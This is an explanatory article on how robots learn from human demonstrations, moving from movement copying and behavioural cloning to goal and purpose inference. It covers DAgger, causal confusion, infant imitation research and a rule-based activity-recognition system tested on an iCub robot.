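# How robots learn the purpose of what people do, and what it means for human safety

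## What does it mean for a robot to learn the purpose of an activity?

In learning from demonstration, a person performs a task and software works out from the performance how a robot can do it. Engineers also call this imitation learning or programming by demonstration. Programming a robot's movements by hand is slow and expensive, and people who can't write code can still show a robot what to do. It is less clear what the robot should learn from the demonstration. It might copy the person's movements, repeat the same steps in the same order, or work out what the person was trying to achieve and find its own way to do it. In 2019 four robotics researchers argued for the last approach, which they called "purposive learning".

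For example, a carton jams in a factory's packing machine. A worker switches the machine off, moves a box out of her way, pulls out the jammed carton and restarts the machine. Her employer wants a robot to learn the job from her.

### Demonstrations, policies and rewards

In a demonstration, a person performs a task and a robot learns from it. The worker could take hold of the robot's arm and lead it through the job (kinesthetic teaching). She could steer the robot from a distance with a joystick, or with a headset and hand controllers (teleoperation). Or she could do the job with her own hands while cameras or motion-capture sensors record her (passive observation). Both *ATG-MoE* (2026), a paper on assembly robots, and *Human-to-Robot Interaction* (2026), a paper on learning from video, divide the field into these three methods.

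Guiding the arm yields dense, precise data that already fit the robot's body. *Towards Forceful Robotic Foundation Models* (2025), a literature survey, points out that these data can include forces, since the robot can record how hard the person pushes the arm and how hard the objects push back. One of the survey's examples is inserting a capacitor into a circuit board, where too much pressure would do damage. But the method is slow and tiring, and a careless teacher can break a sensor.

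Being filmed takes almost no extra effort from the worker. Robohub's *One shot imitation from watching videos* describes a robot that put a peach into a red bowl after watching a person do it, and presents video as a much easier way to give a robot a new goal than teleoperation. But the footage shows a human hand and the robot has a gripper, so the software has to map what one body did onto what another can do. Simple imitation fails at this, according to *Human-to-Robot Interaction*. Ordinary video also doesn't directly record how hard the worker pulled. If the robot cannot copy her movements, it has to learn something else about the job.

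The other basic terms come from machine learning. A *state* is the situation as the robot's software represents it, including the camera image, the angles of the arm's joints and whether the machine is running. An *action* is what the robot does next, such as closing its gripper. A *policy* is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next action. *Behavioural cloning* is the most direct way to obtain a policy from demonstrations. It trains the network to output the action that the demonstrator took in each recorded state.

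A *reward function* is a numerical score over situations or actions that represents what an agent is trying to achieve. For the packing machine, it might give one point for every minute the machine runs with no carton stuck in it and subtract ten for a crushed carton. In the usual notation, a policy π(s) returns an action for a state s, while a reward function R(s, a) returns a number for taking action a in state s. The reward function determines how good a result is but not how to achieve it, so two robots with different arms could share one reward function and still need different policies.

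### Cheng's three strategies

*Purposive learning*, a 2019 article in *Science Robotics*, claims that reasoning about what people's activities mean gives robots a powerful way to learn from people. It was written by Gordon Cheng and Karinne Ramirez-Amaro of the Technical University of Munich (TUM), Michael Beetz of the University of Bremen and Yasuo Kuniyoshi of the University of Tokyo. Cheng set out the argument in a TUM interview, *Professor Gordon Cheng on new learning strategies for robots*, and the account that follows is based on that interview rather than on the article.

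Cheng said that humans and animals use three strategies to imitate others. An appearance-based learner copies movements exactly as they look. An action-based learner picks up which action to take. A purpose-based learner understands what the action is for, and so can carry it out more flexibly.

Cheng's example was washing dishes. A robot that copied one person's movements exactly would probably break a plate, because most robots have bodies very unlike a human's. Programmers could carefully specify the robot's own actions so that it washed the plate, but the same program would fail on a cup or a plate of another size. A purpose-based robot has a general idea of what counts as a dish, what "clean" means and which actions make a dish clean, so it can adapt when someone hands it a cup. Ideally, a person would only have to explain that the dishes should be clean.

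Cheng used a network of ontologies to supply that knowledge. These are structured descriptions of how objects relate to the actions they allow. For example, people can soak a sponge or rub it over something, but they are unlikely to slice a sausage with it. To gather such relations, his laboratory built a kitchen sink in virtual reality, had many people of different builds and habits wash virtual dishes in it, and used software to break their behaviour down into separate actions. He expected robots to reuse the resulting database for other tasks.

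Cheng's three robots are an illustration, and Cheng gave no failure rates for any of them. *Purposive visual imitation for learning structured tasks from videos*, a Stanford thesis, supports part of the argument. It reports that learning a demonstrator's goal from video generalises better than learning trajectories or sequences of actions. The evidence on dishwashing itself is less clear. Guo (2023), in a thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, built a system that took key poses from a single filmed demonstration in a laboratory kitchen and reproduced the task with predefined movements. He then tested it in a home kitchen with a different layout and appearance. If such a method copes with a new kitchen, some of the flexibility that Cheng credits to purpose may be possible without learning the purpose.

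It is also unclear how much Cheng's word covers. "Clean dishes" describes a state of the world, but leaves out why anyone wants the dishes clean and what the washer must not do while cleaning them, such as scald a child standing at the sink. These omissions matter more at a packing machine than at a sink, so it helps to split Cheng's third strategy in two.

### Four levels of description

A *goal* is the state of the world a person is trying to bring about. A *purpose* is the goal together with why the person wants it and the limits within which she pursues it. A robot could record the worker's job at four levels, from lowest to highest: movements, action sequences, goal and purpose.

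| Level | What the robot would record | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | The path of her hands and arms over time, with forces if she guided the robot's arm | Which parts of the motion matter |
| Action sequence | Switch off machine, move box, pull out carton, switch on machine | Which steps serve which, and whether any of them could go |
| Goal | No carton stuck, machine running | Why anyone wants this, and which ways of getting there are forbidden |
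| Purpose | The goal; the reason (today's orders must leave with their contents whole); the limits (no hand near the mechanism while it can move, no box left across the walkway) | What to do when the reason and a limit pull apart |

Most of the information in the last row never appears on film. The worker has no reason to mention the orders or the walkway while she works, so a robot could learn about them only by being told, by using general knowledge about factories, or by inferring them from what she does.

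In the earlier *Abstraction Levels for Robotic Imitation*, Lopes, Melo and colleagues (2010) distinguish replicating observed movements, replicating observed effects on the world, and acting toward an inferred goal. At their middle level, the robot reproduces what happened to the objects, whereas in Cheng's it reproduces the action. They add that a method at a more abstract level can build on the output of one below it. For example, a robot that infers goals still needs to detect that a hand has closed on a carton.

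A system can reach a lower level without reaching a higher one, though. Suppose a system correctly labels the event "switch off machine" every time it sees the worker do it. It has learned to tell that event from other events, but the label would be just as correct when she switches the machine off to go home at the end of a shift. The label doesn't distinguish the two occasions, and a robot needs to tell them apart to decide whether to switch the machine on again.

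Inferring the goal from the actions is no safer. A natural way to do it is to compare the scene before and after the task. Afterwards the carton is gone, the machine is running, and the box is somewhere new. The comparison would include the box's new position in the goal, although the worker only needed the box out of her way. *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Huang, Chao and colleagues, 2019) explains that people demonstrating a task can achieve some subgoals unintentionally, so the goal of a video is often ambiguous even when the actions are clear. It is worse when the comparison misses something the worker did intend. The final scene doesn't show that she switched the machine off, because it is running again by then. A robot that kept only the end state would omit the one step that protected her hand.

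More demonstrations help with part of this. *Robot Programming by Demonstration*, a handbook chapter by Billard, Calinon and colleagues (2008), describes a standard method: record the same task several times under slightly different conditions and treat whatever stays constant as essential. The essential parts get a high weight in a score of how faithful an imitation is, and the robot searches for the movement that scores highest. Over ten jams, the box would be in ten different places, or absent, but the worker would always switch off the machine before reaching in. The robot could learn to ignore the box and use the switch. It would still have no information about why the switch matters, and so no basis for deciding what to do at a machine with two switches, or when a colleague has her hand in the other side.

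Lopes and colleagues review evidence that people begin to separate means from ends very early. In one experiment, infants saw an adult light up a panel by touching it with her forehead. When her hands had been free, 69% of the infants later used their own foreheads, but only 21% did when she could not use her hands. The researchers interpreted this to mean that the infants saw using the forehead as part of her intention only if she could have acted differently. Children do not always separate means from ends, however. Three- and four-year-olds who watched someone get a reward out of a transparent box copied a plainly useless first step, which chimpanzees tended to skip.

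The infants' reasoning could help or mislead a robot at the packing machine. The robot might infer that the person moved the box only because it was in the way, and rightly skip that step when the way is clear. It might also infer that the person switched off the machine only because human hands are soft, and conclude that a steel gripper can go in while the machine is running. Both inferences have the same form, but whether the second is acceptable depends on limits that are part of the purpose, such as keeping people nearby safe and not damaging the cartons if the gripper snags.

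Researchers tend to blur these distinctions, especially when they use the words "intention" and "purpose". *Understanding the intention of human activities through semantic perception* (2015) has "intention" in its title, but the 85% accuracy it reports for the Munich recognition system is for recognising what a person was doing. *Robots learn by imitating other robots* (2026), a WashU report on a method for passing skills between robots of different builds, uses "intentions" to mean goals described in ordinary language. In *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a "purpose" is what users want the robot to achieve. Users tell the robot the purpose by speech, so it doesn't need to infer it from anyone's behaviour.

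### From block assembly to purposive learning

According to Billard and colleagues, programming by demonstration first attracted attention in manufacturing at the start of the 1980s, as a way to cut the cost of programming robots by hand. An operator steered the robot through the task while the system stored positions and forces. Software then divided the recording into subgoals and linked them with simple point-to-point movements. Later versions turned the recording into if-then rules built from terms such as "in contact" and "close-to". Engineers had to define in advance how near counted as close.

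Kuniyoshi, who later co-wrote the 2019 article, worked with two colleagues to develop "Teaching by Showing", in which a person does an assembly task by hand in front of stereo cameras instead of handling the robot. Kuniyoshi, Inoue and Inaba (1991), in a Japanese paper on the method, describe a system that turned the camera recordings into a symbolic description of the actions, then translated that into commands for a robot arm. Two years later, *Qualitative Recognition of Ongoing Human Action Sequences* (Kuniyoshi and Inoue, 1993) reported an experimental system that recognised block assembly as it happened.

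*Learning by watching* (Kuniyoshi, Inaba and Inoue, 1994) describes a robot system that went beyond replaying a list of steps and worked toward a goal. The system, built at the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tsukuba, divided a continuous performance into meaningful units and identified each operation in real time. It then analysed which operations depended on which others and used those dependencies to build a hierarchical plan of the task. Given another workspace where the blocks started out differently, it filled in the plan afresh and carried it out to reach "an equivalent goal". This is the third level in the table, reached with toy blocks. The dependencies showed that one block had to be in place before the next, but not why the structure was being built or what limits applied to how the robot built it.

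In the same year, Ikeuchi and Suehiro (1994) used a related approach in *Toward an Assembly Plan from Observation, Part I*. They assumed that every assembly step aims to bring a face of the object in hand into contact with the objects around it, and for each change of contact they prepared a model of the task that would produce it. When the system detected a change, it could look up the task and generate the robot's motion. This meant that the designers had decided in advance what a person could be trying to do. Their list doesn't cover a worker who switches off a machine, because her purpose has nothing to do with which surfaces touch.

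During the same period, researchers, sometimes the same ones, also worked on copying movement. *ETL-Humanoid* (Kuniyoshi, Cheng and Nagakubo, 2003) describes a full-body robot that began to copy a person's arm movements when the person turned to it and started demonstrating them. This is close to what Cheng later called the appearance-based strategy. In 2008, Billard and colleagues summed up the trade-off between the two traditions. Systems that represent a skill as symbols can learn hierarchies, rules and loops, but only if engineers first supply the basic movements. Systems that represent a skill as trajectories can encode very different kinds of motion, but cannot reproduce complicated high-level skills.

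The 2019 proposal is mainly symbolic, and its breadth is new. Kuniyoshi's 1994 robot learned the structure of a block-building task by watching that task. The Munich group wanted knowledge that would also apply to other tasks. TUM's *Purposive Learning*, a page on the project, describes rules drawn from watching people make pancakes, make sandwiches and set a table, and reports that the rules worked in different kitchen scenes. Cheng also had factories in mind. He said in the interview that a machine can assist much more effectively once it understands what a person is doing and can conclude what that person "will – or should" do next. These can differ, as when a tired worker may be about to reach into a jammed packing machine with the power on but should turn it off first.

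## Why is copying what a person does not enough?

A robot that copied the worker at the packing machine could fail in four ways. Its body differs from hers, so the same movements may have different results. Small errors may take it into situations she never showed it. It may respond to the wrong cue. The next jam won't look quite like the one she cleared. Researchers have found ways to fix each of these problems without teaching the robot what the job is for, so the case for teaching it the purpose depends partly on how well those fixes work.

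### Different bodies

Roboticists call the problem of matching one body's actions to another's the *correspondence problem*. Suppose the worker's arm is 70 cm long and the robot's is 90 cm, and she straightens her arm to touch the jammed carton. If the robot sets its joints to the same angles, it will try to put its gripper 20 cm past the carton's near side. The robot could follow the path of her hand instead, but its joints may not bend the way her wrist does, and a two-fingered gripper doesn't hold things where her fingers did. It could also ignore her body and reproduce the carton's path. Each option defines "the same action" differently, and the recording doesn't show which definition is right.

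Some of what the worker does also depends more on her body than on the job. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (Kroemer, Niekum and Konidaris, 2020) defines the reward for a task as R = G − C, where G is specific to the task and C is a background cost that depends on the robot. People have such costs too. If the worker pulls the carton out with both hands because it is heavy for her, a stronger robot has no reason to use two arms.

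The best reply to this argument is to record the robot's movements instead of the person's. If a person guides the robot's arm or steers it remotely, she solves the correspondence problem herself, so the robot has no human movements to translate into its own. But this gives up the convenience of ordinary video. The argument therefore counts against copying people from film, but much less against copying in general.

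### Small errors over a long job

Suppose she does guide the arm, and engineers train a policy on the recordings by behavioural cloning. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the training objective as follows:

π̂ = arg min over π in Π of E[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from d(π*)

Here π* is the demonstrator's policy, Π is the set of policies the software can choose from, and ℓ(s, π) is a penalty for choosing a different action from hers in state s. The weakness is that training minimises the policy's errors over d(π*), the distribution of states the demonstrator encounters. Once the robot works alone, its own actions determine which states it encounters next. If it grips the carton off-centre, the carton tilts. If the demonstrator never tilted one, the robot has no example to follow and is more likely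 to make another mistake.

Let ε be the rate at which the policy departs from her choices, measured in her states, and let T be the number of steps in the job. J is the expected total cost of a run in which each step costs between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell had proved in an earlier paper that

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the extra cost would be only about Tε. T is squared because the robot has T chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps.

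Take an error rate of 0.01 per step and a job of 100 steps:

| What a mistake does to later steps | Expected mistakes in 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Nothing (Tε) | 1 |
| A wrong output becomes the next input, as in an example by Kääriäinen that Ross and colleagues cite | about 29 |
| The robot stays lost for the rest of the run | about 37 |
| Upper bound (T²ε) | 100 |

The upper bound is useless for these numbers, since a job of 100 steps can't contain more than 100 mistakes. The two middle rows are more informative. A policy that agrees with the worker 99% of the time in the situations she encounters herself could still get around a third of the job wrong.

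Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Engineers first train a policy on ordinary demonstrations and let it run. The demonstrator then labels the states it got into with the actions she would have taken, and the engineers add these labels to the data and train again. After enough rounds, the bound becomes

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + O(1)

where ε is now the error of the best available policy over the states visited in training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. With u = 1, the example gives one extra mistake plus a constant. For a carton nudged sideways u is small, because she could quickly straighten it. But nobody can undo a crushed gripper. In the worst case u grows with T, and the advantage over plain cloning disappears.

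The researchers tested DAgger on two video games. In a kart-racing game, a person demonstrated the steering on a track that floats in space. Cloning did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and never showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles, where it had no example to copy. DAgger's player met those situations in training and learned to get out of them.

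A half-trained policy can fail harmlessly in a game, but at a packing machine, a person would have to stand by while the robot made mistakes with real cartons and a real mechanism.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that plain cloning is not inherently as bad at long jobs as the bound suggests. They train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more heavily the less probability it gave to the demonstrator's action, and they analyse whole runs instead of single steps. Under the older analysis, a job twice as long needs four times as many demonstrations to keep the total shortfall in reward the same. They prove that twice as many can be enough, and that a longer job needs no extra demonstrations if the total reward at stake doesn't grow with its length. They also prove that live corrections cannot improve on this in general without further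 assumptions about the policies.

The proof holds only if the set of candidate policies includes the demonstrator's own, the policy uses the same parameters at every step, and the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state. People don't meet the last condition, since the worker may pull with her left hand today and her right tomorrow. Foster and colleagues show that the quadratic penalty can be unavoidable when demonstrators vary, although it goes away if mistakes are recoverable in roughly the sense that DAgger needs. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the imitation worse, but the demonstrators were trained programs rather than people. They accept that in practice cloning is probably unstable and corrections probably help, and they say the theory is still too coarse to capture this.

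The two results are compatible because Ross and colleagues take the error rate per step as given, while Foster and colleagues study how quickly errors shrink as demonstrations accumulate. A policy whose error rate stays at 1% per step would still do badly over 100 steps, but the T² bound doesn't prove that copying can't work for long jobs.

### The wrong cue

More data also doesn't help if the policy learns to respond to the wrong thing. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light, but it drives badly on the road because it brakes only when the light is already on. Another network trained on the same images with the dashboard hidden has to rely on the view of the road,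 and drives well.

The packing machine could produce the same fault. Suppose a lamp lights up as soon as someone switches the machine off. The recordings would show the lamp lit while the person's hand is on the switch, so the robot could learn to turn the switch only when the lamp is lit. It would then never switch the machine off, because the lamp stays dark until somebody does.

De Haan and colleagues tested for this in five simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained two policies on the same demonstrations but gave only one of them the demonstrator's previous action, which appeared as a number on the screen in the Atari games. Both policies reached almost zero error on demonstrations held back from training. When the policies then controlled the task themselves, those trained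 without the previous action approached the demonstrator's performance as the data grew, while those trained with it needed many more demonstrations or never got there. In Pong, the policy that played worse had predicted the held-out demonstrations better.

People and programs tend to repeat what they were doing a moment ago. Assuming that a demonstrator will repeat their last action is therefore a good way to predict their next one, but a poor way to decide when to change course. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and points out a limit of the earlier tests, in which the experimenters had added the misleading cue by hand.

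De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from a setting where nobody planted a cue. Wang and others trained driving policies in the video game GTA V with and without a record of the car's recent path. The policy with the record was better at predicting driving held out from training, but it drove little more than half as far (144.92 versus 268.95), needed more interventions (2.94 versus 1.30) and had more collisions (6.49 versus 3.38). The collision counts vary widely, so distance is the more reliable comparison. This matters for safety testing because an engineer who checked the policies only against held-out demonstrations would have picked the worse driver.

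To fix this, De Haan and colleagues let the robot experiment. They train one network that can act on any subset of the factors in a scene, then try different subsets to find out which factors matter. With 30 factors there are over a billion subsets, so the method estimates each factor's contribution separately. It can judge a subset by asking the demonstrator about the states where the candidate policies disagree most, or by running the policies and comparing their total scores. Comparing scores worked better, and in the hill and hopping tasks tens of trial runs closed most of the gap. Asking the demonstrator did not help in the Atari games. The method also needs the scene to be split into separate factors, which camera images don't provide, and the team had tested it only in fairly simple artificial settings.

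A total score is information about what the task is for, so the more successful version of this remedy already goes beyond copying. Other remedies still work within copying. The copycat paper's method relies on knowing that the misleading cue is the previous action, and it needs no trial runs during training. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the experimenter's freedom to choose how each run starts, and needs neither scores nor further questions to the demonstrator. It tests the method on two simple control problems. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people were looking, which would help with the lamp if the worker never glanced at it. That paper still describes causal confusion as a common problem, so none of these methods seems to have solved it.

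### The scene changes

A movement that cleared one jam may not clear the next. Kroemer and colleagues explain that small changes in the starting position can have an especially large effect when a robot handles objects, because the physical constraints change each time the gripper makes or breaks contact. If the carton is two centimetres to the left, the gripper may miss it.

This objection is decisive against replaying a recorded movement but weaker against a policy, which takes in a new camera image at every step and can steer toward a displaced carton if its training included enough displaced cartons. Hardware can also help. Kroemer and colleagues mention soft grippers that take the shape of whatever they hold. Guo's kitchen system may be another example of flexibility without a goal. Researchers were still testing the limits of such flexibility in 2026.

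Children seem to need far fewer examples, and roboticists are interested in how they do it. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested forty 18-month-olds with five objects he had built so that no child could have seen them before. He divided the children into four groups of ten. One group watched an adult perform an act with each object three times, such as pulling a dumbbell-shaped toy apart or dropping a string of beads into a cylinder. A second group saw the adult try and fail three times, with his hand slipping off the dumbbell or the beads falling beside the cylinder. The other two groups were controls who saw neither the act nor an attempt at it. Each child then had 20 seconds with each object.

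The children who had seen only failures performed the intended acts about as often as those who had seen successes. A policy trained on the failed attempts by behavioural cloning would instead learn to drop the beads on the table. In a second experiment, a mechanical device with pincers made the same slipping movement on the dumbbell, and children who watched it pulled the toy apart less often than those who had watched a person. Meltzoff concluded that 18-month-olds understand people, but not machines, in terms of goals and intentions.

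Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, offered a simpler explanation, that children may have worked out what to do from the objects themselves. They showed some 19-month-olds only how the objects looked before and after the act, with a screen hiding what the adult did. Others saw the relevant parts of the objects placed in contact, but neither the act nor an attempt at it. Over the full 20 seconds, both groups produced as many of the target acts as children who had watched a success or a failed attempt. But when the researchers counted only each child's first action, children who had seen the full act did better. An earlier study by Bellagamba and Tomasello had also found that seeing the end state alone was not enough.

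The dispute matters less to a robot designer than to a psychologist, because on either account the children weren't copying movements. But if Huang, Heyes and Charman are right, a robot might accomplish a lot using knowledge of objects and their *affordances* (the uses they offer), without inferring what a person intends.

There are more serious doubts about the experiment in which infants copied an adult's forehead touch mainly when her hands had been free. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) showed 27 infants aged 14 months an adult touching a lamp with her forehead, and tested them a week later. For 14 of the infants, the adult was using both hands to hold a blanket around herself.

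Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that the infants had been distracted by the blanket. They repeated the experiment and got a similar result. When the adult's hands were free, 10 of 14 infants copied the head movement, and when her hands were occupied, 4 of 14 did. They then added a group in which the adult wore the blanket throughout a five-minute warm-up, so it was no longer new to the infants. Her hands were just as occupied, and the infants had even longer to notice. If they were reasoning about her constraints, few should have copied her, but 11 of 15 did. In a fourth group, her hands were free but red smiley faces stood on the table as a distraction. In that group, 8 of 15 copied her, which was not significantly different from either of the original groups.

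These experiments are small, with about 15 infants per group, but rational imitation doesn't easily explain the result with the familiar blanket. Paulus and colleagues had already proposed another explanation, that infants copy the head movement when the adult's posture matches their own. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) dispute this explanation in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* also reports no evidence of rational inference. Roboticists can still use the principle that people choose sensible ways to reach their goals, but they shouldn't cite the lamp experiments as proof that one-year-olds already apply it.

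A tool-use study also gives some support to the idea that knowing the purpose of an action helps a learner. *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use a Tool by Observation?* describes a test of seventy 16-month-olds with a toy car they could reach only with a rake. Some saw an adult pick up the rake and pull in the car. Others first saw her stretch toward the car and heard her say "I can't get it". According to *Infants' Understanding and Production of Goal-Directed Actions*, an editorial that summarises the work, infants were more likely to learn to use the rake when the adult had first shown what she wanted. Her reaching may also have drawn their attention to the car. Either way, the adult made her goal clear before she started, and the worker at the packing machine could do the same for a robot in one sentence.

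### Does the robot have to represent the goal?

Copying movements is fragile, but a robot may not need an explicit representation of the goal to do better. A policy trained with DAgger has no separate component representing "no carton stuck, machine running". With enough corrections, it might still free cartons from wherever they jam, and an observer would naturally say it was trying to clear the machine. The difference would show in a situation the corrections never covered, such as a machine with a second switch. A robot with an explicit goal could work out a new sequence of actions there, provided it had the right goal and knew how the machine worked.

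A robot that learns a person's goal could also learn the wrong one, for the same reason that a robot that copies actions picks up the wrong cue. This problem, called *causal confusion*, affects reward functions as well as policies. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments in which robots learned a reward function from people's choices between pairs of trajectories. In all three tasks tested, the learned reward depended on the wrong features, even when the robots had many choices to learn from. At the packing machine, such a robot might conclude that its employer wants the lamp lit.

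Designers can combine the two approaches. Ross and colleagues suggested, as future work, that a planner with a learned cost function could help a copying policy predict what the demonstrator would do.

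## How can a robot recognise an activity with rules and a knowledge base?

To learn anything more general than movements, a robot needs a description of what the person is doing, but a camera gives it only pixels. In *Understanding the intention of human activities through semantic perception* (2015), Ramirez-Amaro, Beetz and Cheng, who also co-wrote the purposive learning article, used a few if-then rules to produce such a description. Their system processed videos of people making sandwiches and pancakes, and named what each hand was doing while the video played. A humanoid robot called the iCub then performed its own version of the activity.

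### Three facts about each hand

The system finds hands and objects by colour. The researchers manually chose a range of colours for each object. The software keeps the pixels that fall within the range, traces the outline of the patch they form and finds its position. It then averages that position with those in neighbouring frames to smooth out jitter. This is fast enough to run live on a robot, but every object needs its own colour that stands out from the background.

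From these positions the software works out three attributes for each hand:

- *Hand motion* is "move" if the hand's speed is above a threshold and "not move" if it is below.
- *Object acted on* is the object that the hand is approaching.
- *Object in hand* is an object whose distance from the hand is close to zero.

Hand motion has a third value, "tool use", for a hand that holds one object while acting on another. *Automatic Segmentation and Recognition of Human Activities from Observation*, an earlier paper on the system by Ramirez-Amaro, Beetz and Cheng, describes a procedure with two distance thresholds. An object inside the larger threshold counts as acted on, and an object inside the smaller one counts as in the hand. If one object is in the hand and another is inside the larger threshold, the motion is tool use.

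When someone cuts bread, the system therefore describes the moment only as "tool use, bread, knife". It ignores the path of the arm, the grip and the person's posture. This makes the description crude, but it also lets the system describe two people the same way even if they cut bread differently.

### Growing a decision tree

A *decision tree* sorts cases by checking one attribute at a time until it arrives at a label. To build theirs, the researchers took videos of one person making sandwiches at normal speed and labelled them by hand. They then ran C4.5, a standard algorithm that repeatedly picks the attribute that removes the most uncertainty about the label. *Entropy* measures the uncertainty:

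Entropy(S) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here S is a set of labelled moments and pᵢ is the share of them that belong to activity i. If every moment has the same label, the entropy is zero. The *information gain* of an attribute A is the amount by which splitting the moments according to A reduces the entropy:

Gain(S, A) = Entropy(S) − Σ (|Sᵥ| / |S|) Entropy(Sᵥ)

Sᵥ contains the moments in which A has the value v, and the sum runs over all its values. Larger groups count for more.

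Take eight moments, two from each of four activities:

| Activity | Moments | Hand motion | Object acted on | Object in hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 2 | Not move | None | None |
| Reach | 2 | Move | Something | None |
| Take | 2 | Not move | None | Something |
| Put | 2 | Move | None | Something |

Each activity has a share of 1/4, and log₂(1/4) is −2, so the entropy is 4 × 1/4 × 2 = 2 bits. Splitting on hand motion produces two groups of four. The still group contains two idles and two takes, and the moving group contains two reaches and two puts, so each group has 1 bit of entropy. The average is also 1 bit, so the split gains 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

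Splitting on the object acted on is less useful. It separates the two reaches, but the other six moments are an even mix of three activities, with an entropy of about 1.58 bits. The gain is therefore 2 − (6/8 × 1.58), or about 0.81 bits. Splitting on the object in hand would gain 1 bit, the same as splitting on hand motion, so the tree could start with either. Once the algorithm has split on both, each group contains a single activity.

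In the tree grown from the real sandwich data, hand motion came first. The tree had six rules:

| Hand motion | Object in hand | Object acted on | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not move | None | Not checked | Idle |
| Not move | Something | Not checked | Take |
| Move | Something | Not checked | Put something somewhere |
| Move | None | Something | Reach |
| Move | None | None | Release |
| Tool use | Not checked | Not checked | Granular |

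The researchers use "granular" for activities such as cutting and pouring, which the system can tell apart only by knowing which objects are involved.

Several of these rules would work at the packing machine. The system would label the worker's action "reach" as her hand moves toward the jammed carton, "take" when her hand stops with the carton in it, and "put something somewhere" when she carries the carton away. But if the software tracked the switch like any other object, it would treat the switch as an object in her hand when she rested her hand on it, because there would be almost no distance between them. It would then wrongly apply the label "take" to the step that protects her.

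### Cutting, pouring and KnowRob

A knife can cut bread or spread mayonnaise. To tell such activities apart, the researchers grew a second tree from the granular moments alone, using the names of the objects instead of just "something". When the hand holds a knife, this tree classifies the activity as "cut" if the knife is acting on bread and "spread" if it is acting on mayonnaise.

The system also connects the rules to KnowRob. *Knowledge processing for robots* describes KnowRob as combining encyclopedic knowledge, common sense, task descriptions and records of observed actions. People write some of this knowledge by hand, and the rest comes from observations or the web. KnowRob's ontology defines a cup, for example, as a vessel that has a hollow cylinder and a handle, and that people can use for drinking, mixing or pouring.

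The researchers rewrote their rules in Prolog, a logic programming language, so that the robot could use them together with this knowledge. The Prolog rule for "take" applies if the hand's motion is "standing still" and there is something in the hand. Because the ontology groups objects into classes, a rule about bottles can cover a bottle the system has never seen. If the system can't classify what it perceives, it can use the knowledge base to look for an equivalent description that a rule does cover, so nobody has to rebuild the tree.

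The sandwich videos contained no pouring, so when the system processed a pancake video, it detected tool use with a pair of objects that matched none of its rules. It searched a file of activities it had learned since training. It found no match, so it displayed the two objects on a screen and prompted the user to name the activity. The user answered "pour", and the system wrote the new rule itself and saved it. It learned "flip" in the same way.

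This makes the system easy to extend, since one word from a person replaces a new round of training. However, only tool use can trigger the question, because the other five rules already cover every other combination of attributes. At the packing machine, the system would therefore misidentify what the worker was doing at the switch and never ask about it.

### From a label to a movement

Each label called a routine that programmers had written beforehand, so the iCub did not learn its movements from the videos. For "reach", the robot's cameras located a printed marker, software calculated the joint angles that would bring the hand to it, and the right arm moved there. For "pour", the programmers had set how far the robot should tilt the bottle, because flat video doesn't easily reveal the dynamics of a movement and a person's dynamics wouldn't suit the robot anyway. Prewritten routines avoid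 the correspondence problem but limit what the robot can learn by watching. If a user names an activity that has no routine, the robot can recognise it from then on but does nothing in response.

The robot starts a routine once it has seen the same label in seven frames in a row, which prevents it from reacting to a single bad frame. The paper reports this wait as a decision time of 0.12 seconds. Seven frames take 0.12 seconds in the sandwich videos, which run at 60 frames per second. The paper gives the same figure for the pancake videos, but these run at 24 frames per second, so seven frames would take about 0.29 seconds.

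Either way the system is quick, because its rules depend on what the hand is doing now. The paper contrasts it with a method based on "Object-Action Complexes", which recognises an action by its effects. That method would have to wait until the end of pouring, which took about four seconds on average, to identify it. But the faster method's label does not show whether the action worked.

The robot doesn't check its own results either. If a routine fails, it goes on to the next activity in the video. An iCub that failed to grasp the bottle would still make the pouring movement with an empty hand. A robot trying to get pancake mix into a pan would need to notice that none had arrived. The iCub therefore takes a sequence of actions from the video, not a goal.

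### How accurate was it?

The overall figure of about 85% combines tests under quite different conditions:

| Activity | What the rules received | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Making a sandwich, same person as in training | Descriptions labelled by hand | 92.17% |
| Making a sandwich, different person | Output of the colour tracker | 81.74% |
| Pouring pancake mix, after the user had named it | Output of the colour tracker | 88.27% |
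| Flipping the pancake, after the user had named it | Output of the colour tracker | 76% |
| Setting a table | Descriptions labelled by hand, with random noise added | 91.53% |

The sandwich tests suggest that the rules worked better than the vision system. Accuracy fell by about ten points when a tracker replaced the human labeller, although the person in the video also changed. The researchers blame the tracker, which often lost the knife between the hand and the bread. The table-setting result shows that rules learned from sandwiches can transfer to another task, but that test bypassed the vision system, so its result isn't comparable with the three middle results.

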